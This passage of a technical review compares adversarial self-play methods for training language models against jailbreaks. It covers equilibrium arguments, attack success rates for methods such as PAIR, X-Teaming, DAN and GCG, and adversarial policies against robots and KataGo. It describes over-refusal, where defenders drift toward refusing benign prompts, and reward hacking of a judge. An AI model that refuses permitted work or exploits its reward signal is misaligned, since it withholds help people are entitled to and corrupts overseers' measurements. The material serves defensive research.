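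Even so, the rewards favour caution. Suppose H = R = 1 and a prompt has probability p of being harmful, given everything the defender can see. Refusing earns 2 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is benign, for an average of 2p. Complying earns −2 or +2, for an average of 2 − 4p. Refusing is better whenever p is above one third, and a larger H lowers that threshold. Since the attacker is learning to make benign prompts look harmful, the best possible defender will refuse some of them.

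### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained five defenders, including an "abliterated" Llama, which had its refusal behaviour removed. They tested the defenders on 11 fixed benchmarks, nine of harmful requests and two of benign ones, and also ran three adaptive attack methods against the three Qwen models. The table gives results for two of the harmful benchmarks and one of the benign ones, before and after training.

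| Defender | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Suspicious-looking benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87% → 54% | 27% → 18% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% → 49% | 28% → 16% | 99% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74% → 37% | 13% → 6% | 99% → 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% → 21% | 26% → 14% | 98% → 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99% → 24% | 65% → 22% | 99% → 81% |

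The Qwen models improved on all nine harmful benchmarks and the ordinary Llama on eight. Against PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising its attack based on the defender's replies, the success rate fell from 30% to 15% on the 3B model and from 22% to 11% on the 14B model. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, remained effective. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62% on the 3B model, but only from 88% to 80% on the 7B and from 76% to 66% on the 14B. That test used 50 harmful goals, so the change on the 7B model amounts to four goals.

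These defenders are clearly not at the equilibrium in Theorem 1. Late in training, they gave harmless answers to nearly all of their own attackers' prompts, yet more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked on the 14B model. At equilibrium those attacks would fail, because otherwise the attacker could gain by switching to them. The attacker trained alongside the defender evidently hadn't found them, which isn't surprising after 200 training steps with a KL penalty that kept it near its starting point. The defender's record against its own attacker is therefore weak evidence about its worst case.

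Some of the improvement would have happened without a game. Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of attacks, and gave both kinds of defender extra training on ordinary conversations. On WildJailbreak, the 14B defender from the game failed 37% of the time, and the one trained on fixed attacks failed 51% of the time. On DAN, a set of role-playing jailbreaks, both failed about 10% of the time. At 7B, the game's advantage on WildJailbreak was smaller (49% against 57%), and it had no advantage on HarmBench. The game therefore helped most on WildJailbreak, which had also supplied the training seeds.

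Other groups have since tested the 7B defender and found smaller gains. On WildJailbreak, Liu and colleagues reported a fall from 86% to 49%, while Wen and colleagues measured a fall from 70% to 44% with Qwen3Guard as the judge. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) measured a fall from 90% to 73%, also on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts. All three groups found that the defender became safer, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how it is measured.

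### A defender that refuses everything

La Malfa and colleagues accept that a defender at equilibrium is safe. But they object that a defender that refuses every request is also at equilibrium, so reaching equilibrium doesn't mean the model is useful.

A game with two prompts is enough to see why. One prompt is harmful and the other benign, and the defender can answer or refuse each. As in the theorem, a refusal earns 0, answering the harmful prompt earns −1 and answering the benign one earns +1. The defender has four policies:

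| Defender's policy | Reward if the attacker sends the harmful prompt | Reward if the attacker sends the benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse the harmful one, answer the benign one | 0 | +1 |
| Answer both | −1 | +1 |
| Answer the harmful one, refuse the benign one | −1 | 0 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for the attacker to always send the harmful prompt and the defender to refuse both prompts. The attacker can't gain by switching to the benign prompt, because the defender refuses that too and the reward stays at 0. The defender would lose 1 by answering the harmful prompt, and changing how it treats the benign prompt would make no difference because the attacker never sends it.

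If the defender instead refuses the harmful prompt but answers the benign one, the attacker has even less reason to switch to the benign prompt, which would give the defender +1. This is also an equilibrium with value 0, as is every policy in between, such as answering the benign prompt 30% of the time. Equilibrium therefore doesn't determine whether the defender is useless or ideal, because an attacker whose reward is the negative of the defender's has no reason to send a prompt that the defender could answer well.

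La Malfa and colleagues prove this for games with any number of prompts. If an attacker that sends only prompts on which helping earns nothing changes a share δ of what it sends, the best reward available to the defender changes by at most 2δ. A few benign prompts therefore give the defender only a weak incentive to be helpful.

In the two-prompt case, refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium if the game forces a fixed share s of prompts to be benign. Refusing both prompts still earns 0, but answering the benign one earns s on average. Self-RedTeam's benign seeds force such a share, so the objection applies more to the game in Theorem 1 than to the training Liu and colleagues ran. Wen and colleagues' stricter equilibrium also rules out refusing everything here, because a defender that responds optimally to every prompt must answer the benign one.

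Benign seeds haven't always been enough to keep the defender from refusing benign prompts. In one variant of Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning and the extra training on conversations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell to 2%, but the defender answered only 53% of the suspicious-looking benign prompts, down from 98%. With Qwen2.5-14B, the same variant still answered 95%. A low attack success rate on its own can therefore mean that the defender has moved towards refusing everything.

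Two of Self-RedTeam's developers, Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, have since accepted this point in a paper they co-wrote, *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that refusing everything is optimal in a game that scores only safety, and concludes that equilibrium alone doesn't guarantee that a defender is useful. It proposes choosing, among the defenders that never fail, the one that is most helpful in the worst benign case. A defender must then be safe before its helpfulness counts, so it can't trade one for the other.

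### One set of weights for both sides

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes each side can change its policy while the other stays fixed. This isn't possible in Self-RedTeam, because the attacker and the defender are the same network and every update changes both. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the attack.

Let π be the shared model, and let the gradient ∇log π of a text be the direction in which its weights must move to make that text more likely. Training scales the gradient by the reward, so the two roles contribute

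g_D = E[r ∇log π(y_D | y_A)]  and  g_A = −E[r ∇log π(y_A)]

and the model moves in the direction g_D + g_A. When the defender resists an attack and r is positive, the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds and r is negative, the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

With separate models, that is exactly how both sides ought to learn. To see what sharing adds, take a small step of size η that trains only the defender. The attacker's expected reward changes by approximately

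−η‖g_D‖² + η(g_A · g_D)

The first term is the ordinary effect of a better defence and would also appear with separate models. The second exists only because the attacker and defender share weights. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product g_A · g_D is negative, and learning to defend also makes the model worse at writing attacks. La Malfa and colleagues expect the gradients to oppose each other. The model would then settle into what they call self-consistency, in which it mostly produces attacks it can already handle.

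The algebra proves only that the roles can interfere, and it would take experiments to show whether they do. The product could be close to zero, since the two roles have different instructions and a large network may handle them with mostly different weights. It could also be positive, if knowing how attacks work helps a model recognise them. Wen and colleagues make the same objection to shared weights, and so does *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which adds that the attacker might start refusing to write attacks.

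### Separate adapters on a frozen model

Training two separate models would fix this, but it roughly doubles the memory needed. La Malfa and colleagues propose a method that uses less memory, called anchored bipolicy self-play. They freeze the original model and train two small adapters, one for each role, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 32,000 numbers to train instead of a million. The adapters added between 1% and 3% to the size of the models. Training the defender's adapter doesn't change the attacker's, so the term g_A · g_D disappears, and each side affects the other only through the text it writes.

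La Malfa and colleagues compared attackers by having each one rewrite 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. In cross-play, each method's attacker faced the other method's defender. In a second test, both attackers faced the same untrained Qwen model.

| Attacker | Cross-play, 3B | Cross-play, 7B | Untrained model, 3B | Untrained model, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 17% | 18% | 35% | 24% |
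| Shared weights (Self-RedTeam) | 6% | 6% | 18% | 9% |

The attackers with their own adapters did better by 11 or 12 percentage points in cross-play and by 15 to 17 points against the untrained model. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large with 100 requests per test. The test against the untrained model is more informative because a cross-play result also depends on the opposing defender.

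Interference between the roles is only one possible explanation, though. At 3B, the Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote comments about how to improve the prompt instead of an attack. At 7B it did write proper attacks, but they averaged 90 tokens, compared with 251 for the attacker with its own adapter, and they disguised the request less well. These results are consistent with interference, but the two methods also differ in how many weights they train and in their learning rates. A cleaner test would compare training both roles through one shared adapter with training each through its own.

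The advantage in attack also doesn't carry over reliably to defence. At 3B, the defender with its own adapter was much safer than Self-RedTeam's. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 72% of the time, compared with 89% for Self-RedTeam's, and DAN attacks 32% of the time, compared with 60%. At 7B the results were mixed, and at 14B Self-RedTeam did better on five of seven measures of how the defender handles harmful requests. Perhaps larger models have enough capacity to keep the two roles apart. Training with separate adapters can also be unstable. One 7B run collapsed within 100 steps and answered only 3% of benign test prompts.

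Wen and colleagues trained two complete models, again with opposed rewards for safety. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against their 7B defender 20% of the time, compared with 44% for Self-RedTeam's in the same tests. Separation can't explain all of this improvement either, since they first taught their attacker 20 rewriting strategies from worked examples. In this experiment, continuing to train the attacker after that lesson made the defender more useful but not safer. When they froze the attacker instead, so that only the defender learned, the attacks succeeded 13% of the time, but the defender's answer rate on the benign prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that sound dangerous, was 81% instead of 95%.

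### Does exact opposition prevent degenerate solutions?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, make the strongest claim for exact opposition. Their system, Safety Self-Play, also uses one model in both roles. A judge scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful goal), and the rewards are

r_att = (score − 1)/4  and  r_def = (5 − score)/4

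The two sides' rewards always add up to 1, so the game is strictly constant-sum, but subtracting ½ from each reward would make it zero-sum without changing what either side should do. Wang and colleagues argue that this opposition stabilises training and prevents degenerate solutions in which both sides' rewards improve together.

A zero-sum game rules out collusion, such as an attacker sending easy prompts so that both sides score well, because two scores that add up to 1 can't both rise. But it doesn't stop the defender from refusing everything. All 5,000 training goals are harmful, and a refusal scores 1 on every prompt, which earns the defender the maximum reward. Refusing everything was one of many equilibrium policies in the two-prompt game, but here no other policy can beat it, whatever the attacker does.

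When the two roles share weights, adding their exactly opposed rewards together also makes them cancel, fully or partly. Wang and colleagues write the training objective as the expected value of λ·r_att + r_def, where λ sets the weight of the attacker's reward. Since r_def = 1 − r_att, this equals 1 − (1 − λ)·r_att. At λ = 1 it is 1 whatever the model does, and below 1 it is a weaker version of the defender's objective. The model can therefore learn to attack only if training credits the attacker's reward to the text of the attack and the defender's reward to the answer, as in the gradients g_A and g_D above.

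Despite these concerns, the reported results are good. Wang and colleagues trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested each against six attack methods. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 32% and 96% of the time. After training, the rates were between 1% and 4% on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, and mostly below 9% on Vicuna-7B and Mistral 3 8B, though the paper reports both 5% and 10% for one attack on Vicuna.

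A policy that maximises the reward would refuse every prompt, including safe ones. Training must have stopped well short of that policy, because the three defenders tested refused only about a quarter of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that models tend to refuse. They probably kept answering because they were helpful to begin with and ordinary requests look little like the attacks they learned to refuse. Models under four other defences refused 28% to 36%, but the comparison leaves out the untrained models, so we can't tell how much caution the training added. The defenders also lost some general ability. Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 85% to 75%.

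Part of the safety gain comes from replaying past failures rather than from the zero-sum rewards. The system keeps a pool of goals for which the attacker found no working attack and attacks that the defender didn't resist. During training, it replays these, giving priority to those with the lowest rewards and those it has replayed least. Without replay, attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1–3% to 4–6%.

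Wang and colleagues also tested their system without the unified model, in which attacker and defender share weights. Attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B rose to between 5% and 7%, so sharing seems to have helped the defender in their system. The shared-weights attacker succeeded on 59% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o and 44% against Gemini 2.0, about the same as Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained without a defender role (58% and 43%). This conflicts with La Malfa and colleagues' finding that sharing produces much weaker attackers. The two systems differ in their judges, training goals and use of replay, so whether sharing weakens the attacker may depend on the rest of the training method. Nobody has yet compared shared and separate weights with everything else held equal.

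## What changes when the attacker's reward is not the defender's loss?

Giving the attacker a separate reward avoids rewarding it for failures that nobody wanted it to look for, but also weakens the guarantee that came with exactly opposed rewards. It is harder to tell whether separate rewards produce safer defenders, because the researchers who argued for them changed several other things at the same time.

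Those researchers are Anselm Paulus and colleagues at Meta, who describe a system called AdvGame in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*.

### The gibberish objection

In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly. Paulus and colleagues object that this makes the attacker's task too easy. An attack that makes the defender produce gibberish succeeds, because gibberish is neither a useful answer to a benign request nor a good response to a harmful one. The attacker can therefore learn to confuse the defender instead of extracting harmful content, and the defender gets little practice against the attacks that matter.

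On harmful requests, their judge looks for deflection, which means steering the user towards safe, related information. It gives 8 to 10 for an excellent deflection, 3 to 5 for a bare refusal, and 0 to 2 for either unreadable text or a direct answer to the harmful request. An attacker rewarded with the negative of this score would earn about as much for eliciting gibberish as for eliciting a full set of harmful instructions.

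Other scoring schemes are less vulnerable to gibberish. In Self-RedTeam, the zero-sum system from the previous section, the classifier would probably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. If both parts of the reward have size 1, then on a harmful prompt the attacker receives −2 for a refusal, 0 for gibberish and +2 for a harmful answer, so it still gains most from a harmful answer. On a benign prompt, gibberish would count as a harmless answer and give the defender its maximum reward, so the attacker has no incentive to provoke it and the defender has no incentive to avoid it.

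In a zero-sum game, any penalty the defender receives for producing gibberish is an equal reward for the attacker. Raising the penalty gives the attacker more reason to provoke gibberish, but lowering it leaves the defender freer to resort to it. With separate rewards, both can be penalized when the defender produces gibberish.

### How AdvGame swaps the goals

AdvGame starts from a harmful or benign request, which the attacker rewrites. The attacker's goal on each kind of request is the defender's goal on the other kind:

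| Original request | The defender earns reward for | The attacker earns reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflecting it | Getting an answer that complies |
| Benign | Complying with it | Getting a deflection |

The attacker therefore tries to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. Suppose a good deflection scores 9 for deflection and 0 for compliance, while a full answer scores 0 for deflection and 9 for compliance. The two sides' rewards add up to 9 in both cases, as in a constant-sum game. The swap changes the game mainly for answers that are bad by both standards, such as gibberish, which scores 0 on both and so rewards neither side.

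In practice, AdvGame's judge compares outputs instead of giving each one a reward, because Paulus and colleagues consider language models better at choosing between two texts than at scoring one. Training on a single request goes like this:

1. The attacker writes two versions of the request.
2. The judge checks whether each version is faithful, meaning that it keeps the original intent.
3. The defender answers each faithful version twice.
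4. For each version, the judge picks the better answer: the more compliant one if the request was benign, or the better deflection if it was harmful.
5. The judge compares the two versions by their better answers, using the opposite standard. A faithful version automatically beats an unfaithful one, and if neither is faithful, the request contributes nothing.
6. Both models learn from the winners and losers.

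Using the better answers in step 5 means that the attacker trains against a slightly stronger defender than the current one.

The updates use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which follows from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Z, with R now standing for the reward. Solving for the reward gives

R(a) = β log(π*(a) / π₀(a)) + β log Z

Subtracting the reward of one text from that of another cancels Z, which is far too large a sum to compute. DPO then assumes that text w beats text l with probability σ(R(w) − R(l)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training makes the judge's actual choices as likely as possible by minimising

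−log σ(β log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π(l) / π₀(l)))

This raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, measured against the reference model.

DPO can also learn from texts that a different model wrote, so AdvGame has moving-average copies of the attacker and defender write all the training texts. These copies change more smoothly than the models being trained, and they become the final models when training ends.

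### A different kind of equilibrium

The safety theorem for zero-sum games relied on the attacker switching to any prompt that hurt the defender. AdvGame's attacker doesn't increase its reward by switching to a prompt that produces only gibberish. The equilibrium therefore doesn't limit how badly the defender might do against someone with other goals, such as disabling a company's assistant.

Paulus and colleagues argue instead that their game has exactly one equilibrium, because the KL penalty gives each side a single best policy. The penalty also makes the attacker at least occasionally send every prompt its reference model might write, so the defender can't ignore benign prompts as it could in the refuse-everything equilibrium.

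However, their derivation lets the defender's best policy depend on the original request and whether it was harmful, while the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could have come from a harmful or a benign request, the best answer depends on how often the attacker produces it from each, so the defender's problem is no longer independent of the attacker. A unique equilibrium also needn't be safe, because the KL penalty leaves some probability on every answer the reference model might give, including unsafe ones.

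### Results against Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues trained AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared the defenders with Self-RedTeam's, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. For Qwen, they tested the Self-RedTeam defender that Liu and colleagues had released, and for Llama they trained one from the public code.

| | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
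|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN attacks that succeed | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Benign XSTest prompts answered | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 88.0% |

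On Qwen, AdvGame's defender was much safer on all three sets of attacks. Among attacks that adapt to the defender, PAIR succeeded 7% of the time against AdvGame's defender and 37% against Self-RedTeam's. But GCG, which uses the defender's own weights to search for strings that break it, succeeded 25% of the time against AdvGame's defender and 23% against Self-RedTeam's. The strings GCG finds are often unreadable, and AdvGame's defender never trained on unreadable ones because a KL penalty keeps its attacker to readable language.

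The extra safety didn't make Qwen less capable in general. Its score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 55.5 to 61.3, while Self-RedTeam's defender scored 52.2.

The defenders did refuse more benign prompts from WildJailbreak. The share they answered fell by about 6 percentage points on Qwen and 29 on Llama. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop on Llama to the attacker, which they think is too weak to write many benign prompts that look convincingly harmful, so the defender doesn't learn to answer them. They note that their Llama version of Self-RedTeam has the same problem. But the Llama defender that Liu and colleagues trained answered 94% of these prompts, and both groups found that the original model answered 98% to 99%. A weak attacker therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the Self-RedTeam baseline for Llama may be worse than the method's usual result.

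AdvGame also defends poorly against DAN role-playing attacks, reducing their success rate on Llama only from 49% to 42%. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, two defences that work on a model's internal activations, held that rate to 1% and 0% on the very similar Llama 3 8B. However, they reduced the model's general ability more, scoring 22 and 21 on ArenaHard, compared with AdvGame's 41. AdvGame's defender stops 94% of WildJailbreak attacks but only 58% of DAN attacks, so it has learned to resist the kinds of attack it met in training rather than jailbreaks in general.

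### What explains the difference

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in much more than the attacker's reward. It trains separate models, learns from comparisons, and uses a different optimiser and weight averaging. Its judge for Qwen is a 32-billion-parameter general model instead of a 7-billion-parameter classifier. Each AdvGame run could also use far more computation, up to 768 GPU-hours (48 hours on 16 GPUs), compared with 8 to 16 GPU-hours for Self-RedTeam (two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type).

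The direct test would be to train AdvGame with the zero-sum preferences restored and everything else unchanged. None of the reported experiments does this, but several of them help to narrow down the explanation. These are the attack success rates on Qwen:

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
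| AdvGame with DPO (the full method) | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Full method, attacker frozen | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Full method, judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Full method, no weight averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The version with GRPO is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It has the swapped goals and separate models, but its judge gives scores and it trains without weight averaging. It closes only 1.9 of the 12.1 points between Self-RedTeam and the full method on HarmBench, but 18.8 of 32.6 on WildJailbreak. These gains can't be attributed to the swapped goals alone, because this version also has separate weights, a different judge and a larger training budget.

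Weight averaging matters more than anything else in the table. Without it, AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, despite its swapped goals. But when Paulus and colleagues added averaging to the GRPO version, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 22% to 56%, perhaps because GRPO needs samples from the current model.

When the judge scored answers one at a time, both models earned higher rewards on the validation prompts, but the defender did worse on the benchmarks. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, meaning that the models had learned to exploit errors in the scores. They suspect the same happened with a smaller, 7-billion-parameter judge, which also gave higher rewards.

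The most direct evidence about the attacker's objective comes from freezing the attacker in AdvGame. The frozen attacker learned to format its output correctly but was never trained to succeed, so it had no adversarial objective. If the swapped goals accounted for most of AdvGame's advantage, removing them should have eliminated most of it. The defender lost 0.4 points on HarmBench, 8.1 on WildJailbreak and 4.7 on DAN, but it was still much safer than Self-RedTeam's defender. Most of the improvement must therefore come from how the defender learns, unless training an attacker on zero-sum rewards is worse than not training it. The gibberish objection implies that it could be, but nobody has shown that this happened in Self-RedTeam.

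### AdvGRPO, between the two camps

The rewards in AdvGRPO, the system that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft, are exactly opposed on one point and separate on the others. GPT-4.1 marks each item out of 10, and four formulas turn the marks into rewards between 0 and 1:

| Reward | Formula | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, A | a(c + d)/200 | How well the answer matches the harmful goal (a), how harmful it is (c), how detailed it is (d) |
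| Prompt, P | f(s + h)/200 | How faithful the attack is to the goal (f), how well it follows its assigned strategy (s), how coherent it is (h) |
| Thinking, T | m(n + q)/200 | How committed the attacker's reasoning is to the attack (m), how concise it is (n), how faithful it is to the goal (q) |
| Helpfulness, H | ad/100 | How well the answer matches a benign request (a), how detailed it is (d) |

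The attacker's reward is A plus half of P. Attackers that reason before writing also receive half of T, because their reasoning often leads them not to attack. The defender's reward is 1 − A on harmful requests and H on benign requests, which do not involve the attacker.

On harmful requests, the rewards A and 1 − A are as opposed as in any zero-sum game, yet the attacker gains nothing from gibberish. Gibberish doesn't match the goal, so a is 0, and multiplying by a makes A 0 too. The defender can still benefit from gibberish, because any answer with A = 0 earns it full marks on a harmful request. Bullwinkel and colleagues block one way of exploiting this by giving the defender nothing if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script.

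If the rewards are added directly, and A varies a lot within a group of attacks while P hardly varies, GRPO's advantages will mostly reflect A. AdvGRPO therefore uses a variant called GDPO, which standardises each reward within the group before adding them, so that the chosen weights determine how much each one counts.

The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1, then with a Qwen2.5-7B defender, the two taking turns to train for ten steps each. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker, the resulting defender failed on 8.1% of HarmBench attacks, 31.7% of WildJailbreak attacks and 25.7% of DAN attacks. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the rates were 4.7%, 21.2% and 24.0%.

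Bullwinkel and colleagues set these figures beside the ones that Paulus and colleagues published, but the two groups used different judges. They measured the original Qwen at 18.8% on HarmBench, for instance, and Paulus and colleagues measured it at 31.6%. It is fairer to ask what share of successful attacks each method eliminated, relative to the original model in the same paper:

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
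|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 47% | 41% | 0% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 53% | 68% | 13% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 57% | 63% | 35% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 75% | 75% | 39% |
| AdvGame with DPO | 85% | 88% | 72% |

AdvGame with GRPO and AdvGRPO with the smaller attacker both train a 7B attacker and a 7B defender with GRPO. AdvGame swaps the goals, while AdvGRPO opposes them on harmful requests, and the two perform about equally on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. The comparison is rough because the judges and training schedules differ, but it gives no evidence that swapping the goals is what makes the defender safer.

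The same caution applies to the results on benign prompts. Neither method much changed how often the defender answered benign XSTest prompts. The rate went from 96% to between 94% and 96% with AdvGRPO, and from 82% to 81% with AdvGame. On benign WildJailbreak prompts, the rate fell from 99% to 96% with the smaller attacker and to 89% with the larger, stronger one, which also made the defender safer.

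Bullwinkel and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time and ran each version three times. On WildJailbreak, the average attack success rate was 22% with the full method, 30% without separate standardisation of the rewards, and 32% without the attacker's initial training. They explain that a defender facing an untrained attacker quickly dominates, since resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Both effects are plausible, but the standard deviation between runs was 15 to 17 points for the two reduced versions, so three runs can't establish how large the effects are. With this much variation, chance could also partly explain why AdvGame's result was 8 points worse with a frozen attacker.

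### Few systems are strictly zero-sum

Zero-sum and non-zero-sum rewards differ less in practice than in theory, because every system adds reward terms that only one side earns. GPT-Red also varies its rewards with the kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues often use symmetric rewards when the attacker writes directly to the defender and a program can check who won. They give the two sides separate rewards when injections are hidden in web pages or files.

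| System | Rewards on which the sides are opposed | Terms for the attacker only | Terms for the defender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Harmfulness of the answer; whether a refusal was appropriate | Correct format; keeping the request harmful or benign | Correct format |
| AdvGame | None exactly; compliance against deflection | Automatic loss for an unfaithful attack | None |
| AdvGRPO | A against 1 − A on harmful requests | Prompt quality; quality of reasoning | Helpfulness on benign requests; no reward for switching script |
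| GPT-Red, direct injections | Often, whether the defender broke its instructions | No reward for an invalid attack | None stated |
| GPT-Red, hidden injections | None exactly; achieving the attacker's goal against ignoring it | No reward for an invalid attack | Finishing the user's task |
| GPT-Red, jailbreaks | Closeness to a maximally harmful answer | Rejection of implausible conversations and of attacks that already contain the harmful content | None stated |

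Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO also charge each model its own KL penalty, so even Self-RedTeam isn't strictly zero-sum.

These additions alter what an equilibrium guarantees. Take a zero-sum game with reward r for the defender and −r for the attacker, and add a term f(x) that the attacker alone earns for its prompt x. At equilibrium, −r(x) + f(x) is at most the attacker's current average, −r̄ + f̄, and r̄ is at least 0, as in the earlier proof. Together these give

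r(x) ≥ f(x) − f̄

If a prompt earns the attacker as much extra reward as the attacker's usual attacks do, the defender's expected reward on that prompt is still at least 0. If it earns the attacker d less, the defender's expected reward can be as low as −d. A penalty for invalid attacks therefore weakens the guarantee for the prompts it penalises. This does no harm if no real adversary could send those prompts, but if the validity check wrongly rejects realistic attacks, the defender may remain vulnerable to them.

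## What have adversarial games outside language shown?

Experiments with simulated sports and the board game Go have shown that an attacker rewarded only for winning can beat a strong defender with play that looks absurd. In these experiments, training the defender against one such attack usually left it vulnerable to variations of that attack. Separate research on choosing training tasks has produced two objectives, regret and learnability, that have rarely been used against language models. Regret rewards the attacker for how much better a stronger player does than a weaker one, while learnability favours tasks that the defender solves only some of the time.

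Games avoid two problems that complicate the language-model results. The rules determine who won, so the attacker can't exploit a judge's mistakes, and the rules also specify which moves the attacker may make.

### Attackers that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked neural networks that control simulated robots in two-player contests. The contests were sumo wrestling, a penalty shoot-out, and a game in which a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. These networks had learned through self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each network and trained an attacker against it for 20 million steps. The attacker received one reward at the end of each match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, with no separate reward for blocking, kicking or standing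 up.

As the blocker, the attacker won 86% of matches, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker trained through self-play. The attacker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain this, because a blocker that moved at random and one that applied no force each won less than 1% of matches.

To find out how the attacking blocker was winning, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position.

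| | Blocker wins when the runner can see it | Blocker wins when the runner can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

A runner that can't see its opponent does worse against an ordinary blocker but almost always beats the attacker. The attacker was therefore winning by influencing what the runner saw rather than by blocking its path.

The method worked less well in sumo, where a player that falls over loses at once. There the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. In 88% of matches, one defender fell over trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when both players had four-legged bodies, perhaps because these give the attacker fewer joint positions it can use to confuse the defender.

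Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to beat the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both kept most of its skill, losing to the ordinary blocker 57% of the time instead of 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original attacker had. The new attackers tripped the runner by lying in its path, which is closer to blocking than what the original attacker did.

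The original defenders were trained through zero-sum self-play, which Liu and colleagues later used for language models. If a defender and its training partner had reached a Nash equilibrium, no new opponent could have done better against the defender than the partner did. The attackers' win rates show that at least some of these pairs had not reached equilibrium.

These problems also appear in more recent robotics work. *Keep on Going* (2025) argues that an attacker whose reward is the exact opposite of the defender's may stop improving, which leaves the defender prepared only for weak attacks. It instead gives the attacker a separate reward for safety failures. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), agents revise attacks on a humanoid robot, and defences against those attacks, in response to each other. The robot failed in 30 of 40 runs with an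 attack and no defence. With a defence against the attacks that had caused those failures, it reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go

The robots were not especially good at their sports, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

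The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against a strong version of KataGo, so training started with an early, weak version and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

The first attack to emerge exploited a quirk of scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo was trained on, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, however hopeless their position. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed too early, and the attacker then passed too and won on points. The attack worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing whenever a pass could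 change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

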